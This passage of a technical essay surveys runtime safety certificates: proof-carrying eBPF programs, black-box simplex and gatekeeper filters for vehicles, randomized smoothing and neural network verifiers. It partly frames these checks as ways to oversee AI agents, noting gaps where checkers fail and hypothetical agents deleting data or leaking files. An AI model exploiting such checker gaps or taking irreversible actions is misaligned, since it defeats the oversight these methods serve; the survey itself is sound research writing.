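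The 79% comes from one collection and may not hold for rejected programs in general. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), a maintainer of eBPF, replied on the developers' mailing list that many of the failures he had looked at were similar, and asked which other gaps in the verifier the collection covered. Sun answered that the 512 programs came from 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source code with different settings. He had kept those that the verifier analyzed in different ways, but had only a rough list of the kinds of error.

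A delay of three seconds is usually tolerable when a program is about to run for days, but programs in Sun's system have to wait at loading for both the proof search and the check. *Keel* describes Proof-Carrying BPF, which removes the search from this wait. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance, finds the necessary proofs and stores them in the program file, as Necula and Lee's assembler did. Wu, Feng and colleagues also move the search out of the kernel in *VEP*, but they ask programmers to annotate their code to help the search.

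Proofs could even make loading faster. Fink's prototype gives the kernel loop invariants that an outside program found using a solver. The checker only has to confirm that an invariant holds when the loop starts, that each pass preserves it, and that it is strong enough to justify every memory access, whereas the existing verifier goes through the loop repeatedly. In early experiments, this worked particularly well for larger programs, but the prototype currently supports only some eBPF programs.

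The proof checker becomes part of the kernel's security boundary in all of these designs. An error in the checker could admit a malicious program, which is why *Keel* argues for a formally verified checker. An attacker might also send a malformed or extremely long certificate, so Fink wants explicit limits on the certificate's structure and the checker's work.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Such limits are necessary because a correct proof can be enormous. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two sets so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible for those from 1 to 7,825.

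The certificate for the possible case is the division itself, which a computer can check in a second. The other case is impossible because 7,825 doesn't fit into either part. Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one part and 625 and 7,800 in the other, and 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825². But proving that *every* valid division does this requires ruling out all the other divisions, and nobody knew a short argument for that.

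Heule and colleagues translated the problem into a formula in which a true-or-false variable for each number indicates the part it belongs to. For each triple, the formula requires that the three numbers are not all in the same part. They split the task into a million cases and gave each to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. If there are none, the solver can output a proof, a long list of changes to the formula. No change may turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one, so if the list ends in a plain contradiction, the original formula had no solution.

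The work took about two days on 800 processor cores:

| Task | Processor time |
|---|---|
| Splitting the problem into cases | 21,900 hours |
| Solving the cases | 13,200 hours |
| Checking the proof | about 16,000 hours |

Finding the proof took only 2.2 times as long as checking it. An average case took 48 seconds to solve and 61 seconds to check, so checking was slower if the time spent splitting the problem into cases is excluded. A single core would need almost two years to check the whole proof. The checking method is efficient in theory because its running time grows at most with the cube of the input's size, but it still takes a long time on an input of almost 200 terabytes.

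Even compressed, the proof took up 14 terabytes, too much to share conveniently, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate that contains only the list of cases. Checking the result requires first running the solver on each case again to recreate the proof, which takes about 13,000 hours. This brings the total checking time to about 29,000 hours, more than 80% of the time the original solution required.

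Improving the prover can greatly reduce the time a proof takes. Heule and colleagues tuned how their solver split the problem, which cut the time to 35,000 hours from the roughly 300,000 it would have needed with standard settings. But they had deliberately chosen an extreme case, an open question in mathematics that had resisted earlier attempts. The proofs in Sun's system are millions of times smaller, partly because each one covers only a short stretch of a program. The proof of a safety claim about a large system could fall anywhere between these sizes. Such a claim, like the one about 7,825, is that no case of a certain kind exists, and proving it may require checking a vast number of possibilities.

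### Reusable programs and improvised actions

The processor time and delay that such proofs add for an AI agent depend on whether it submits a program or decides each step as it comes. Suppose an agent has to sort 1,000 network packets a second, and finding a proof takes 10 seconds of processor time, as it did for the slower proofs in 1996. If the agent writes a filter, one proof covers all 86 million packets of the first day, which works out to about 0.1 microseconds of processor time per packet. If it judges every packet itself and needs a new proof for each decision, finding the proofs takes 10,000 processors running continuously, and every packet arrives at least 10 seconds late.

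A proof about a single action is often easier to find than one about the whole filter, but at 1,000 packets per second, even a search that took a tenth of a second per packet would occupy 100 processors. The agent that writes the filter could also attempt a much harder proof, because an hour of processor time would average about 42 microseconds per packet over the first day and less as more days passed.

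An agent that has to react to new situations can still reuse a certificate if its actions follow a common pattern. Necula and Lee's Filter 4 accepts packets for one particular port. If the port number were an input instead of a fixed part of the code, a single proof could cover every port the agent might switch to. That proof would have to hold for all permitted inputs, and any action outside the pattern would still need its own certificate.

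The saving also disappears if the agent keeps rewriting its program, since every new version may need a new proof. Repairing a rejected program can also be difficult. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied 235 rejections by the eBPF verifier in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*. They explain that the error message shows where the verifier stopped, not where the program lost the proof the verifier needed, so an agent may have to try several repairs. A few failed attempts hardly matter for a program that will run millions of times, but they add compute and delay to every action if the agent needs a new program each time.

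## Vehicles that check a backup plan in every control step

A car's controller might issue ten commands a second in response to unpredictable traffic, and the car keeps moving while a checker evaluates each one. Engineers often can't certify the whole controller in advance, especially if it is a neural network. They can instead use the kind of runtime check that Dalrymple mentions, which certifies only that the car can still get to safety after each command.

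This idea goes back to the *simplex architecture* of the 1990s. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it as pairing a high-performance but unverified controller with a simple, verifiable backup. A monitor switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. The designers have to prove in advance that the backup can rescue the vehicle from every state in which the monitor leaves the main controller in charge. Checking only that the next state is safe isn't enough, because vehicles have inertia. A car one metre from a wall at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed yet, but no command can prevent the crash. For vehicles with linear equations of motion, a standard calculation produces a backup with this guarantee. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) says there is no direct method for vehicles with nonlinear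 equations.

### A plan with every command

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need for a verified backup controller. In their *black-box simplex* architecture, each control step goes as follows:

1. The main controller reads the vehicle's state and proposes one command.
2. A second controller extends this command into a plan, a sequence of commands that should end in safety.
3. A decision module checks the plan against a model of the vehicle. If the plan passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
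4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the vehicle and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the module keeps repeating it.
5. The vehicle moves, and the next step begins.

The second controller is the prover, its plan is the certificate, and the decision module is the checker. The specification defines which states are admissible, for instance those without a collision. A plan passes only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that under every disturbance the model allows, the state stays admissible while the vehicle executes the plan and then repeats the last command forever.

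Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres, and its stored plan is to brake at once. The main controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one step of 0.1 seconds. The second controller adds full braking after that, and the decision module adds up the distances:

- During the step, the car travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres.
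- It then brakes from 20.2 m/s, which takes 20.2²/16 = 25.5 metres.

The whole plan needs 27.5 metres. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the module accepts the plan. If the obstacle is 27 metres ahead, the module rejects the plan and the car starts to brake using the stored plan, which needs only 25 metres.

The braking may last only a tenth of a second. After one step, the car has travelled 1.96 metres and slowed to 19.2 m/s, and the obstacle is 25.04 metres away. If the main controller now proposes to hold this speed for a step, the new plan needs 1.92 + 23.04 = 24.96 metres, so the module accepts it and the main controller resumes control.

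### Safety, transparency and late checks

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays in admissible states whatever the two controllers output. They assume that the vehicle starts with a permanently safe plan and that the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans.

The proof is by induction on the claim that the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. The initial plan is permanently safe by assumption. If the stored plan is permanently safe at one step, the module either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe plan, and the vehicle executes the first command. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state because permanent safety covers all later steps. The vehicle therefore never enters an inadmissible state.

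A decision module that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, but a parked car would never leave its parking space. A second theorem, on transparency, gives three conditions under which the vehicle always executes the main controller's command:

1. Every command that the main controller proposes is recoverable, which means that a permanently safe plan exists from the state it leads to.
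2. The second controller finds a permanently safe plan beginning with the proposed command whenever there is one.
3. The decision module accepts every permanently safe plan and no others.

The proof follows a recoverable command through the steps. Because the command is recoverable, a suitable plan exists. The second controller finds such a plan, the module accepts it, and the plan's first command is the one the main controller proposed. If the command is not recoverable, the module is right to intervene. If the second controller misses a suitable plan or the module rejects one, the result can be a false block. Safety therefore depends only on the checker, while performance depends on all three components.

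If a check misses its deadline, the module abandons it and sends the next command of the stored plan, just as it would after a rejection. The car may lose some speed, but it stays safe. Each further missed deadline uses up another command, and if every check is late, the car eventually stops. The car also stays safe if a controller crashes or enters an infinite loop, as long as the decision module has a time limit and the crash doesn't affect the module itself. Mehmood and colleagues therefore suggest running the controllers on separate hardware. In their view, the architecture reduces proving safety to making the checks fast enough.

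### Robots and fighter aircraft

The first of Mehmood and colleagues' two case studies simulates robots that start on a circle with a radius of 10 units and have to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The robots receive new commands every 0.3 seconds. The main controller steers them towards their targets, and a second one sends them out of the circle. Both controllers use model predictive control, solving an optimisation problem that looks ten steps ahead. The researchers deliberately limited the optimiser's iterations to make the controllers unreliable.

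In a run with seven robots, the second controller produced an unsafe plan at the eleventh step, and the stored plan kept the robots from colliding. In a run with twelve robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart.

To show that a plan is safe forever, the module also checks that the robots' straight-line paths after the last step do not cross. This test, as Mehmood and colleagues describe it, can accept an unsafe plan. Two robots travelling in opposite directions along parallel lines half a unit apart never cross paths, but they pass much closer than 1.7 units. The second controller is unlikely to produce such a plan because it sends the robots outwards, but the theorem is supposed to hold even if it does.

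The second study simulates groups of F-16 fighter aircraft that start on the edge of a circle and fly towards its centre. The main controller directs every aircraft straight across, which would cause a collision. The second controller uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, and earlier researchers compressed that table into the networks with some loss of accuracy. Most earlier analysis of the system covered only two aircraft at a time.

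The decision module requires a separation of 1,500 feet. At the end of a plan, the aircraft must be flying nearly level and the distance between every pair must have been growing for several seconds. This test is sound if the aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, since the distance between two such aircraft never shrinks once it starts growing.

| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, black-box simplex |
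|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused much wider detours. Mehmood and colleagues do not count how often the stored plan took over in this study.

On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times as fast as real time for each aircraft. The module makes a decision every two seconds, which is enough time to simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft. If a single processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each. An aircraft needs almost two minutes to cross the largest circle, so meeting the two-second deadline would probably take faster code or several processors. The checks are easy to run in parallel because a plan fixes each aircraft's commands, so the module can simulate every aircraft separately.

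### One simulated future or all possible ones

A simulation computes a single future, which is enough only if the model is deterministic and the vehicle's exact state is known. If sensors are imprecise or wind can push the vehicle off course, the module has to check every future the model allows. *Reachability analysis* does this by computing, for each moment, a set containing every state the vehicle might be in.

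Mehmood and colleagues tested this on the seven robots, which together have 28 position and velocity values. They represented each set as a zonotope, a shape stored as a list of vectors. With imprecise sensors, the list had 112 vectors and the calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds. When they added disturbances at every step instead, the list grew to 364 vectors over twelve steps and the calculation took about 2 milliseconds. Both times are below 1% of the 0.3-second control step, but they don't include the controllers' own optimisation.

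The module also rejects more plans when it considers more possible futures. If the car's brakes could deliver anything between 7 and 8 m/s², the module would have to assume 7. The plan to accelerate would then need 31.2 metres, so the module would reject it with the obstacle 30 metres away, although the simulation accepted it at that distance. The rejection would be a false block if the brakes could deliver the full 8 m/s².

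Reachability analysis is also much harder for nonlinear vehicles. Fifteen F-16s have 240 state variables, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that existing reachability tools for such equations would scale that far. They used only simulations to check the aircraft, so the guarantee for the F-16, their more realistic vehicle, does not account for wind or sensor error. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on graphics processors and recomputes the unsafe states while a robot is moving. The solver could account for the road's current friction, for example, but the paper leaves a direct comparison with precomputed sets in a working safety filter for future work.

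### How long the main controller can continue

Black-box simplex checks one command from the main controller followed by a backup. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou's *gatekeeper* (2022) looks further ahead by simulating the main controller up to a switching time and the backup controller from then on. It tries several switching times and commits to the valid plan that switches latest. The vehicle follows this plan until the algorithm finds a new valid one. This gatekeeper is a specific algorithm for robots, unlike the general component in ARIA's programme.

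A plan is valid if it stays within the area the sensors have found safe and ends in a *backup set*, a region where the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. The algorithm can therefore guarantee safety for all later times by simulating only a limited period. In the paper's example, a drone maps the edge of a wildfire. Its backup is to fly directly away from the fire, which works if the drone is faster than the fire can spread. In simulations, the algorithm was roughly 3 to 10 times as fast as model predictive control.

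In *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) simulated three aircraft flying in formation past 24 danger zones. Gatekeeper took 3.61 seconds of computing time in total, compared with 302.65 seconds for a method that optimised entire trajectories. Gatekeeper never entered a danger zone, but the optimiser did because it sometimes failed to find a valid solution. Gatekeeper is fast because it searches over a single number, the time at which to switch to the backup plan. It also had a backup ready, the formation leader's path, which a planner had found beforehand in about 13 seconds.

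A longer look ahead can greatly reduce unnecessary interventions. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared gatekeeper with two alternatives in simulation. Model predictive shielding checks one step of the main controller followed by the backup, much like black-box simplex. A backup control barrier function adjusts each command to keep the vehicle in states from which the backup would work. In the first scenario, a robot must get through a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot can hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car drives along a five-lane motorway.

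| Method | Hallway: main controller in charge | Hallway: average time | Motorway: main controller in charge | Motorway: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8% | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| gatekeeper, one plan at a time | 87.5% | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| gatekeeper, plans in parallel | 87.5% | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

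In the hallway, the two alternatives kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then got through. Checking the plans in parallel cut the delay from 10.86 to 1.30 milliseconds, but it doesn't reduce the total computation and may increase it, since the sequential version stops at the first valid plan.

All these times are shorter than the intervals between checks, which were 100 milliseconds in the hallway and 50 on the motorway. However, they are averages over five trials, so they don't show whether every check finished in time. An occasional slow check is harmless if the vehicle has a stored plan.

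### Moving the search offline

A *control barrier function* does most of the work before the vehicle sets off. It assigns a number h to every state, with h ≥ 0 only in states from which the vehicle can remain safe. In a simple version, every command has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −k·h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive constant. The number h may fall, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it must do so. If the proposed command breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it. Finding that command is a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program.

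For the car, h can be the distance d to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/16.

If the car accelerates at a, then h changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/8). With k = 5 per second and the obstacle 30 metres ahead, h is 5 and the rule permits any acceleration up to 2 m/s², so the proposed command passes. At 27 metres, h is 2 and the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more, so the filter would brake at 4 m/s², half as hard as the stored plan. Checking each command requires evaluating one inequality, with no simulation.

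This works because the car can always satisfy the rule by braking fully, which keeps h constant. For more complex vehicles, it is hard to find a function that leaves a permitted command available in every state. In the formation flight, Agrawal and Panagou also tested a filter whose functions might not have had this property, and aircraft entered the danger zones. The search for a valid function may involve computationally intensive reachability analysis or machine learning, and researchers have begun to ask language models for candidates. In the formula G/N + c, designers do the work G once, and each command adds only the small calculation c.

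With a precomputed *shield*, designers go further and calculate in advance which actions are safe in every state. At run time, the shield only has to look up the state and replace any forbidden action. But the lookup table grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot can instead combine stored results with a short calculation. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) presents a method that computes offline the areas a robot could reach during a set of manoeuvres, including emergency ones. While moving, the robot only has to check these areas for collisions.

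Precomputed sets usually describe continuous motion, but a digital controller acts only at intervals. The car travels two metres in 0.1 seconds, so it can be safe at one check and impossible to keep safe at the next. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) enlarges the unsafe set to include every state from which the vehicle could enter it within one step, so that the filter intervenes early enough.

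The time needed for the check itself can cause the same problem. *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (2026) describes a filter that starts each calculation early enough to finish before the safety margin runs out, and calculates nothing while the margin is large. In a simulated spacecraft manoeuvre, it solved 142 quadratic programs, while a filter that ran at regular intervals solved 2,401. Both kept the spacecraft safe. This reduced the compute by 94%, but the method assumes that the longest possible calculation time and the spacecraft's exact state are known.

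Precomputation also has to allow for conditions that may not arise, which makes it conservative. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reduces this conservatism by analysing the backup controllers in advance and using the results to construct safe regions for the current situation. In three test runs, a backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the vehicle always stayed within one metre of its path.

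### Experiments on real vehicles

Several groups have tested such methods outside simulation. In *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots*, Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) flew gatekeeper on a 0.82-kilogram drone with a small onboard graphics processor. In one variant, the backup plan is to fly to the charging station, and the drone continues its mission only while it has enough battery to get there. They do not report how long the checks took.

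*Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes a planner tested on a race car that fits in a hand. In every cycle, the planner compares 1,024 possible control sequences, each covering the next 0.6 seconds in 30 steps. It ran at almost 60 cycles per second, or about 17 milliseconds per cycle, which amounts to nearly two million simulated steps per second. The car is too small to carry the necessary computer, so a desktop machine did the calculations and sent commands by radio.

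A full-sized car can carry such hardware. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) reports a test in which a professional driver deliberately tried to leave a marked corridor. The filter ran on a desktop graphics card inside the car and received position data 200 times a second. It changed the driver's command in 84.1% of the measurements taken while the car was moving, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way from the driver. The rate would presumably be much lower in normal driving. The filter also kept the car in the corridor when it used moderately wrong values for the tyres' grip. In simulation, it first failed at errors just beyond those tested on the real car.

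*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a delivery robot that ran a learned filter entirely on its own computer and needed a similar tolerance for error. The calculated safety value sometimes dropped slightly below zero, perhaps because of sensor noise or model errors, but the robot did not collide because the filter treated obstacles as larger than they were.

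### When no backup can help

The safety theorem assumes an accurate model of what the vehicle can do. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With the obstacle at 27 metres, the car would follow its stored plan and still hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s. More frequent checks wouldn't prevent this, since each would use the same wrong braking figure. Mehmood and colleagues regard an accurate model as a reasonable requirement because conventional control theory needs one too.

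The check also depends on the vehicle sensing its surroundings correctly. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) assumes that sensors work perfectly within their range, and gatekeeper assumes that any area the sensors identify as safe is safe. If a camera misses a pedestrian, the checker can accept a plan that would hit them.

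The vehicle also needs a safe state that it can reach. A car can pull over and a drone can land. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so the initial backup plan for the F-16s was to fly in circles forever. This is safe only because the model leaves out fuel. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that some robots and environments have no suitable backup. For example, a drone slower than the wildfire might have no safe place it can reach.

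Many actions outside robotics have no such fallback because they take effect in a single step and nobody can reverse them. An AI agent might send a confidential file to a stranger, delete the only copy of a database or make an irrevocable payment. The agent can only decline beforehand, so the certificate must show that the action itself is acceptable, which can be much harder than showing that a car can still stop. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which covers agents that change cloud infrastructure, notes that conventional shields usually protect continuous controllers with formally defined limits, while an agent's mistake may lie in the meaning of a single change. The paper's method provides only probabilistic assurance for such changes.

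Declining or waiting is a useful fallback only if it does no harm itself. When a grid suddenly loses a large power station, leaving the settings unchanged may cause a blackout, and a surgical robot can't always stop safely halfway through a cut. If a certificate might arrive too late in such a case, engineers have to certify an emergency response in advance.

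## Robustness certificates for single predictions of a classifier

A vehicle's safety check relies on a description of the surroundings, which often comes from a neural network that classifies camera images. An attacker can usually change the network's answer by altering a correctly classified image too slightly for a person to notice. A *robustness certificate* establishes, for one prediction, that no change to the input below a certain size would change the answer.

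A common measure of size is the Euclidean distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one value from black to white, or to shift a thousand values by 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels each.

### A vote among noisy copies

The standard method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the first proof of a tight guarantee for the method, which others had proposed earlier. The method replaces the network with a *smoothed classifier*, which returns the class the network is most likely to assign to a copy of the image with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.

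Suppose the network answers "stop sign" for noisy copies of an image with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier also answers "stop sign" for every image within the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2 for p = 0.977.

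The proof is based on the worst network that fits the known value of p. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, all its noisy copies move with it. The vote suffers most if the copies with a different answer all lie in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original image. The boundary is then only Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ standard deviations from the moved image. "Stop sign" keeps its majority as long as this number is positive, so d must be less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof holds for any network design, and no larger radius can be proved from p alone.

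Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Classify n new copies, usually 100,000, and count how many fall into that class.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound on p that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

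### How the radius grows with compute

In the best case, all n copies get the same class. If the true probability of that class were q, this would happen with probability qⁿ. Setting qⁿ equal to the allowed error of 0.001 gives the lower bound p = 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies | Lower bound p | Radius | Time for one ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.11 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.1 seconds |
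| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 110 seconds |

Cohen and colleagues measured the time in the last row on one graphics card for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the times in the other rows are scaled down from it. The much smaller images of the CIFAR-10 collection took 15 seconds each. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the radius by only about 2.5.

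Adding copies increases the radius even less if some of them disagree. If the classifier assigns 1% of them to another class, the radius is about 1.98σ with 1,000 copies and 2.29σ with 100,000, and no number of copies could certify more than 2.33σ. Requiring more confidence reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 unanimous copies, lowering the allowed chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces it from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. This helps a gatekeeper that approves millions of predictions, since its errors add up.

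A larger σ widens the radius without extra computation, but the noise hides details that the network uses. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 67% to 44%.

A certificate covers every image within its radius, but it can rarely be reused in practice. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the radius is at most 0.95. An ImageNet photograph, at the size the network processes, consists of 150,528 numbers. If each of them changed by a single brightness level in the next frame of a video, that frame would be at a distance of 1.52 and need its own certificate. Because the copies are independent, 110 graphics cards could process them in parallel and certify an image in about a second, but a camera that delivered one image per second would keep all 110 in constant use.

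### A certificate without a cheap checker

This procedure outputs a class, a radius and a count of votes. Confirming the count requires running the network on noisy copies of the input again, so checking a certificate takes about as long as generating it. An auditor who uses only 1,000 copies can confirm a radius of at most 2.46σ, even if the original claim was 3.81σ. The auditor also needs fresh noise, or random numbers from a public source as in Dalrymple's scheme, because a dishonest prover could try many batches and report the luckiest one. Smoothing therefore lacks the easy check that McConnell and colleagues require of a certifying algorithm.

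Predicting with the smoothed classifier takes much less time without computing a radius. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### What faster methods give up

Newer methods reduce the number of noisy copies or replace them with a calculation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compared several of them on a data-centre graphics processor:

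| Method | CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing, 100,000 copies | 9.8 seconds | 123.5 seconds |
| Sampling that stops early | 1.2 seconds | 24.9 seconds |
| Second network that predicts the vote | 0.4 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 0.7 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

Early stopping ends the sampling once the estimate of the radius is stable enough, so easy images need fewer copies (*RRISE*, 2026). It keeps the original guarantee. Predicting the vote with a second network is faster, but it has no formal guarantee, and preparing the training data took 180 to 190 hours.

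Laplace-bridged smoothing, Lin and colleagues' own method, runs the network once, approximates its response to noise by a linear function, and draws samples from a simple probability distribution derived from that approximation. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, this cut the time for one network from 690.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds. But the confidence bound applies to the approximation, and the network may behave differently. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, Lin and colleagues report correct, certified answers at radius zero for 8.4% of images with standard smoothing and 85.4% with their method. Since standard smoothing measures the network's actual answers to noisy copies, a gap this large suggests that the approximation misses much of the effect of the noise, which would make the reported radius an unreliable guarantee.

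In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) openly accept a weaker guarantee to reduce the number of network runs. They run the full procedure on a few hundred sample images and use the results to set a confidence threshold. For each later image, they run the network on one noisy copy and approve the prediction if the network's confidence exceeds the threshold. They still use 50 copies to determine the class, so each prediction takes 51 runs instead of 2,000. With 500 sample images, the preparation takes a million runs, which the method saves back after about 513 predictions.

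The new guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs should be approved when an attacker has changed the answer, but the rate may be higher for a particular class of images. The guarantee also assumes that attackers can alter ordinary images but can't control which images arrive. In a test on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the fast method approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for standard smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, it approved 29%, compared with 55%. Zargarbashi and colleagues can recover the lost approvals by running the full procedure whenever the fast one refuses, but this takes 829 runs per image on average, only 2.4 times fewer than running the full procedure every time.

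Another approach is to design the network so that the gap between the scores of the top two classes can't change by more than L for each unit of distance the input moves. If the gap is m for a given image, no change to the image smaller than m/L can reverse the order of the classes. L only has to be established once for the whole network, and each prediction then needs one run and a division. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends such designs to networks with billions of parameters, but the restriction on the network lowers its accuracy. In figures that Zargarbashi and colleagues collected, the two-billion-parameter version gave correct, certified answers for 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of about 0.14, compared with 56.1% for standard smoothing of a much smaller network.

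### Searching every case

Exact verifiers analyse the network's weights instead of sampling its answers. Given a set of inputs, such as all images within a certain distance of the original, they try to prove that no input in the set changes the answer.

A tiny network shows how they work. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

The verifier has to prove that y stays below 1.5. The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, works out a range for each neuron. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so this method only proves that y is at most 2, which is too loose. A better method tracks how each term depends on x. On this range, max(x, 0) is at most (1 + x)/2 and max(−x, 0) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels out, which proves that y is at most 1.

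In larger networks even these linear bounds may be too loose. The verifier then uses *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. Here it could treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately, so that one of the terms would be zero in each case. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how a verifier continues until it proves every case or finds an input that violates the property. Graphics processors can handle many cases at once, but k neurons that might be on or off can produce up to 2^k cases.

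The annual competition for such tools shows what researchers consider a reasonable challenge. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list networks with between 100 and 138 million parameters. The table below gives the time limit for each question, averaged where limits vary or only the total is given.

| Networks | Parameters | Time allowed per question |
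|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. Some questions about the largest network allow changes to only one pixel, while those about the vision transformers allow a small change to every pixel. The benchmark organisers also removed from the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks any images that a fast method could already certify. Still, these time limits are far too long for a controller that issues ten commands a second, unless engineers verify the network in advance.

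### Proofs that another program can check

The competition also shows why a verifier's answer needs a certificate. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one, but the organisers often don't know the correct answer. They can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable test for a report that none exists, so they accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. An AI coding agent did most of the work on vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months, according to Ladner and colleagues. Its users may reasonably want better evidence that its answers are correct than its competition score.

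Some verifiers therefore produce a proof. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes the format that the verifier Marabou uses. The proof is a tree that records how Marabou split the problem. At the end of each branch, all remaining conditions are linear, and the proof lists a multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the sum contradicts the limits on the variables. It also confirms that the branches cover every case.

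In the small network, a counterexample would need y ≥ 1.5. If x ≥ 0, then y = x, and x is at most 1, so y cannot reach 1.5. That rules out this branch, and the same kind of argument rules out the other.

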